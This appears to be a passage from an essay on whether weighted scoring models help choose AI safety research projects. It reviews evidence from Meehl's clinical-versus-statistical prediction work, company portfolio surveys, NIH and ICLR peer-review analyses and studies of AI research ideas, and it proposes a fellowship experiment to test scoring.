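Researchers can more easily test whether scoring improves choices in fields where they can check later whether a patient relapsed, a recruit did well or a paper was cited. Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI safety projects, so the evidence has to come from psychology, company research and science funding.

### Formulas against expert judgment

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* started a long debate. It compared two ways of making a prediction from the same facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and makes a judgment. In the mechanical method, a fixed rule combines them, so anyone who applies it gets the same answer. In nearly all of the twenty or so studies Meehl found, the rule did at least as well as the expert.

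Later reviews covered far more studies. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as expert judgment. Grove, Zald and colleagues put its average advantage at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of studies of health and behaviour. If experts were right 60 times in 100, a rule with that advantage would be right 66 times. Depending on the analysis, the rule was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally.

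These studies gave both methods the same information, so they only test how to combine it. They support adding up each project's scores rather than looking at the scores and picking a favourite. They don't show that the scores are right, such as project B's 2 for tractability. The group's scores are intuitions, but this isn't a fatal problem, since Grove and Meehl include interviewers' ratings among the data that a rule can combine.

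The lack of feedback is more serious. In most of this research, people had recorded outcomes for many similar cases and could check which facts predicted them. Nobody has checked whether team fit predicts anything about alignment projects. Dawes showed that a model can do well without fitted weights, but it still needs criteria that are related to the outcome. Slow feedback also makes intuition less reliable. A doctor sees hundreds of patients a year, while a safety researcher may finish two projects and wait years to learn whether either mattered. Scoring and intuition probably both do worse here than in a clinic, and it's hard to say whose performance drops more.

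Meehl thought people should overrule a formula only when they know a decisive fact that it leaves out. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Such facts are probably more common for research projects than for patients, because each project is unusual. For example, the only person who understands the code for project C might be about to change jobs. But people also see exceptions where there are none, so the group should override the total only for a specific fact that it can write down.

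### Scoring in company research

Companies choose among research projects constantly, and they find out whether a product sells sooner than AI safety researchers find out whether a project helped. According to *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (2023), about 60% of new products that firms approve for launch succeed, but only about 25% of those they approve for development do. Member firms of the Innovation Research Interchange, an industry association, rated their own ability to choose projects and allocate resources at 4 out of 10.

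The article's comparison of these odds to betting on black at roulette is unfair to the firms, because a success rate is a poor measure of skill unless one knows how the rejected projects would have done. If only 5% of those would have succeeded, a 25% success rate would be evidence of good selection.

Robert Cooper, Scott Edgett and Elko Kleinschmidt surveyed 205 American companies about how they choose projects. In *Portfolio management for new product development*, they report that financial methods were the most popular, followed by methods based on business strategy, bubble diagrams (charts that plot projects by factors such as risk and reward) and scoring models. They compared the methods on six measures of performance. The financial methods did worst overall, and the best-performing firms relied more on strategy and scoring.

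This is encouraging, but a survey can't show that scoring caused the better results. Well-managed firms may have more time for scoring, and a firm in trouble may turn to strict financial controls because its products are failing. The firms also reported their own methods and performance, so a manager who was pleased with the results may have described the process too favorably. To separate these explanations, a company would have to introduce scoring in a randomly chosen half of its divisions.

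One plausible reason for the result does apply to safety research. Financial methods depend on a sales forecast, which is mostly guesswork for an early project. A cost-effectiveness estimate for project D, the theory paper, would have the same weakness. But the companies agreed that they wanted profitable products, whereas two safety researchers may disagree about whether a finished project did any good.

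### What peer-review scores predict

Research funding is a closer match, since reviewers score proposals and the results appear years later. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research, gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes two analyses of the same NIH data that seem to contradict each other.

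The original analysis covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score that was one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. These figures adjust for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the panels weren't just rewarding reputation.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. The scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect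 score, 17% produced no citations.

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the choice of measure. Both analyses found the same small average effect, but citations vary enormously between grants. The average grant in the original data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Without the adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse meant 18.6% fewer citations, or about 54. That is 0.09 standard deviations of citations, and squaring it gives the share of the variation that scores explain, just under 1%. In the narrower sample, the scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points and each point worse meant 9.6 fewer citations, which also comes to about 54 per standard deviation.

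Even a small effect can justify scoring if scoring takes little time. Someone who drew four grants at random from this data and picked the one with the best score could expect it to have about 19% more citations than the average grant. For three researchers with six months, a gain of that size is equivalent to about five weeks of work, and scoring four projects takes an afternoon. However, they may not score projects as well as the NIH's panels, whose specialists read applications of up to 25 pages.

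Some of the remaining difference arises because a correlation usually shrinks when the sample leaves out part of the scale, an effect called restriction of range. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell very strong applications from the rest, but found that they had little ability to rank the good applications that scored between 3 and 20. Dropping the worse scores removed some of the easier comparisons.

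Neither analysis includes applications that the NIH turned down, which is a more severe restriction. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, repeats a warning from *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that a correlation among funded grants is not a valid test of how well scores predict results. As a rough calculation, if scores and results had a correlation of 0.19 across all applications, and the funder supported only the best-scoring fifth, the correlation among funded grants would be about 0.09.

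Wang avoids the problem by using papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. He took 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024 and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had 10% more places. Papers chosen by average score would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in later citations than papers chosen by lottery. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average score, did no better than the lottery.

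The average of several raters' scores was informative, but Wang detected no additional information in a lone supporter's enthusiasm. This should worry the researcher who believes in project B. However, the ICLR reviewers were judging finished papers, which is easier than judging plans, and Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers.

Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure if a few projects account for most of the value, as many people in AI safety believe. Wang acknowledges that his result doesn't rule out that lone supporters are better at finding exceptional work. The NIH evidence on exceptional work is mixed. In the original analysis, grants scored one standard deviation worse produced 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations and 16% fewer in the top 5%, so the panels didn't seem to be missing the biggest successes. But in a study of 6,873 heart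 and lung grants that Wang cites, scores predicted which grants led to a paper in the top 10% barely better than chance.

Citations are a doubtful measure of impact. A safety result that few people cite can still matter if it leads one AI company to change how it trains its models. A paper that mainly speeds up AI capabilities might get thousands of citations.

### Scores given before the work starts

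Two studies from 2025 are closer to the group's problem because they had people judge AI research ideas and then compared the judgments with results.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 ideas that experts had already scored, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an AI model. They randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Six of the projects were about safety.

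The early scores predicted the later ones poorly. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the work, at 5.4 out of 10 against 4.6, but lower after it, at 3.4 against 4.0. With so few projects, the correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the human ideas runs from about −0.32 to 0.57, so the method could be anything from harmful to very useful.

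In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied an easier task, predicting which of two methods would score higher on a set of benchmarks. Groups of five experts judged 45 pairs on topics that included alignment, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time, while standard models did no better than guessing. The trained model beat the experts by only seven pairs, but it also got 77% right on the full test set of 1,585 pairs.

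This fits Meehl's findings, because the winning method was trained on recorded outcomes. It is less encouraging for a weighted factor model whose weights a few people chose in a quick discussion. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach, using 11,488 pairs and much smaller models. A similar tool might help with a project like B by predicting whether a new detection method would beat existing ones, but it couldn't predict whether beating them would make anyone safer.

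### Delaying the overall verdict

Some people accept the case for scoring criteria separately but don't want to make the final choice by formula. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a compromise for company decisions. The decision-makers choose a few key questions in advance and rate each one separately, using only the evidence on that question. Nobody may give an overall opinion until all the ratings are on display. The group then discusses the ratings as a whole and votes, without explicit weights.

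The idea comes from Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted success poorly. Kahneman had them separately score six traits, such as punctuality and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old intuitive ratings. Interviewers also made an intuitive rating after scoring the traits, which was useful too, and combining it with the average worked best.

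Dozens of later studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate hiring decisions than unstructured ones. There is much less evidence for the full protocol. The article describes a venture capital firm whose members thought the protocol saved time and had led to better decisions on several investments, but also says that measuring the effects will take years.

The reason for leaving out weights is also weaker than the rest of the argument. It is that executives dislike having a formula decide for them and want room for criteria to interact. Their dislike of formulas affects what they will accept, not what is accurate. The army result supports using both the average and the later intuition. The three researchers could do this by filling in the table, then each giving every project an overall rating from 0 to 10 and comparing those ratings with the totals.

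Leaving the last step to intuition can hide a team member's dislike of risky projects, whereas a formula with a column for tractability shows how much that dislike counts. NIH reviewers also score five criteria and then give an overall score, with no rule connecting the two. *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento et al., 2025) points out that this mixes up risk and return, and registers a field experiment to test whether measuring them differently reveals an aversion to risk.

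### Hubbard's charge of false confidence

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who specialises in measuring uncertain quantities, argues in *The Failure of Risk Management* (2009) that popular scoring methods can be worse than useless. People interpret the levels of a scale differently, and the scales treat unequal steps between levels as equal, so scoring adds errors that weren't in the original judgments. Hubbard argues that scoring also makes people more confident. He cites experiments in which more information or discussion made people surer of their decisions without improving the decisions, and he compares such methods to a placebo.

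Parts of this clearly apply to the invented example. With the same 9 for impact, project B was either the worst choice or the best one, depending on what two points on the scale meant. A lead of 0.05 can also easily seem meaningful to someone who has spent an afternoon on rubrics, weights and a spreadsheet.

The usual reply is that scoring should be compared with unaided choice. Without a table, the group's members still have the same vague ideas about impact and tractability, but they combine them in their heads, where nobody can check them, and the person who speaks first has more influence. Meehl's evidence supports this reply on accuracy. Hubbard could answer that people have another option, which is to estimate real quantities with ranges and practise until their ranges are right about as often as they claim. The group already has estimated chances of success for tractability, but hardly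 anyone in AI safety could produce credible estimates for impact.

The reply doesn't address overconfidence. A model could improve the choice slightly and still do harm overall if it makes the group so confident that they skip the pilot, stop asking outsiders or refuse to drop a failing project. To guard against this, each of the three researchers can write down how likely they think A is to be the best of the four. If anyone writes 80% after seeing the table, rather than something near the 41% from the earlier error calculation, the table has made them more confident than the scores justify.

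### A test that a fellowship could run

A fellowship such as MATS could test scoring directly, because it starts about 120 researchers on projects in each cohort. The weak correlations for its research-plan scores don't settle the question, because fellows wrote those plans halfway through the research. A better test could work like this:

1. Before the programme starts, each fellow writes a one-page plan for two projects that they would be happy to do. A coin toss decides which one they do, so that projects with low scores also get finished.
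2. Three scorers read each plan and give it one overall rating. Three different scorers fill in a weighted factor model, with rubrics and weights fixed in advance, and then give their own overall rating.
3. The programme locks the scores away, so that fellows and mentors can't react to them.
4. A year after the projects end, outside researchers rate the results without seeing names or scores. They use a written scale for how much each result should change what safety researchers or AI companies do. They repeat this after three years.
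5. The analysts compare the blind ratings with the first impressions, the model's totals and the delayed verdicts. They also check whether the top quarter of projects under each method did better than the average project, which is what choosing at random would give.

Using separate scorers in the second step matters because someone who has just filled in a table can no longer give an unaided intuitive judgment.

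The test needs several blind raters per project, because single ratings of research are very noisy. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that two first-round reviews of the same paper submitted to ICLR 2027 have a correlation of only 0.19. If ρ is that correlation, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The correlation the analysts observe is the true correlation times the square root of this reliability. Suppose the model's totals have a true correlation of 0.3 with the quality of the results. The table shows how many projects the test would need for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

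| Blind raters per project | Reliability | Correlation observed | Projects needed | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 | About 460 | 460 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.19 | About 210 | 630 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.22 | About 160 | 800 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | About 120 | 1,200 |

Five raters look like a reasonable compromise, and two cohorts would supply enough projects. Si and colleagues paid $50 per review, and each review took about 52 minutes. At those rates, 800 reviews would cost $40,000 and take about 700 hours. The programme already pays for the research, which was the expensive part of Si and colleagues' study.

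Showing that the model beats chance is much easier than showing that it beats intuition. Suppose first impressions have a true correlation of 0.2 with quality and 0.7 with the model's totals. Detecting the difference would take more than 800 projects, or about seven cohorts. Several programmes would have to share their data to get an answer within a few years. Even that might not settle the question if 5% of projects produce most of the value, because a test with 160 projects would include only about eight of those high-value projects.

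A small group can't run this test alone, but it can check part of its scoring much sooner. When the three researchers choose a project, they can write down their estimate of the chance that it will produce a usable result within six months, and do the same for projects their colleagues are starting. After twenty or thirty predictions, they can see whether the projects they gave a 75% chance succeeded about three times in four. If only half of them did, the group's tractability scores are too high.
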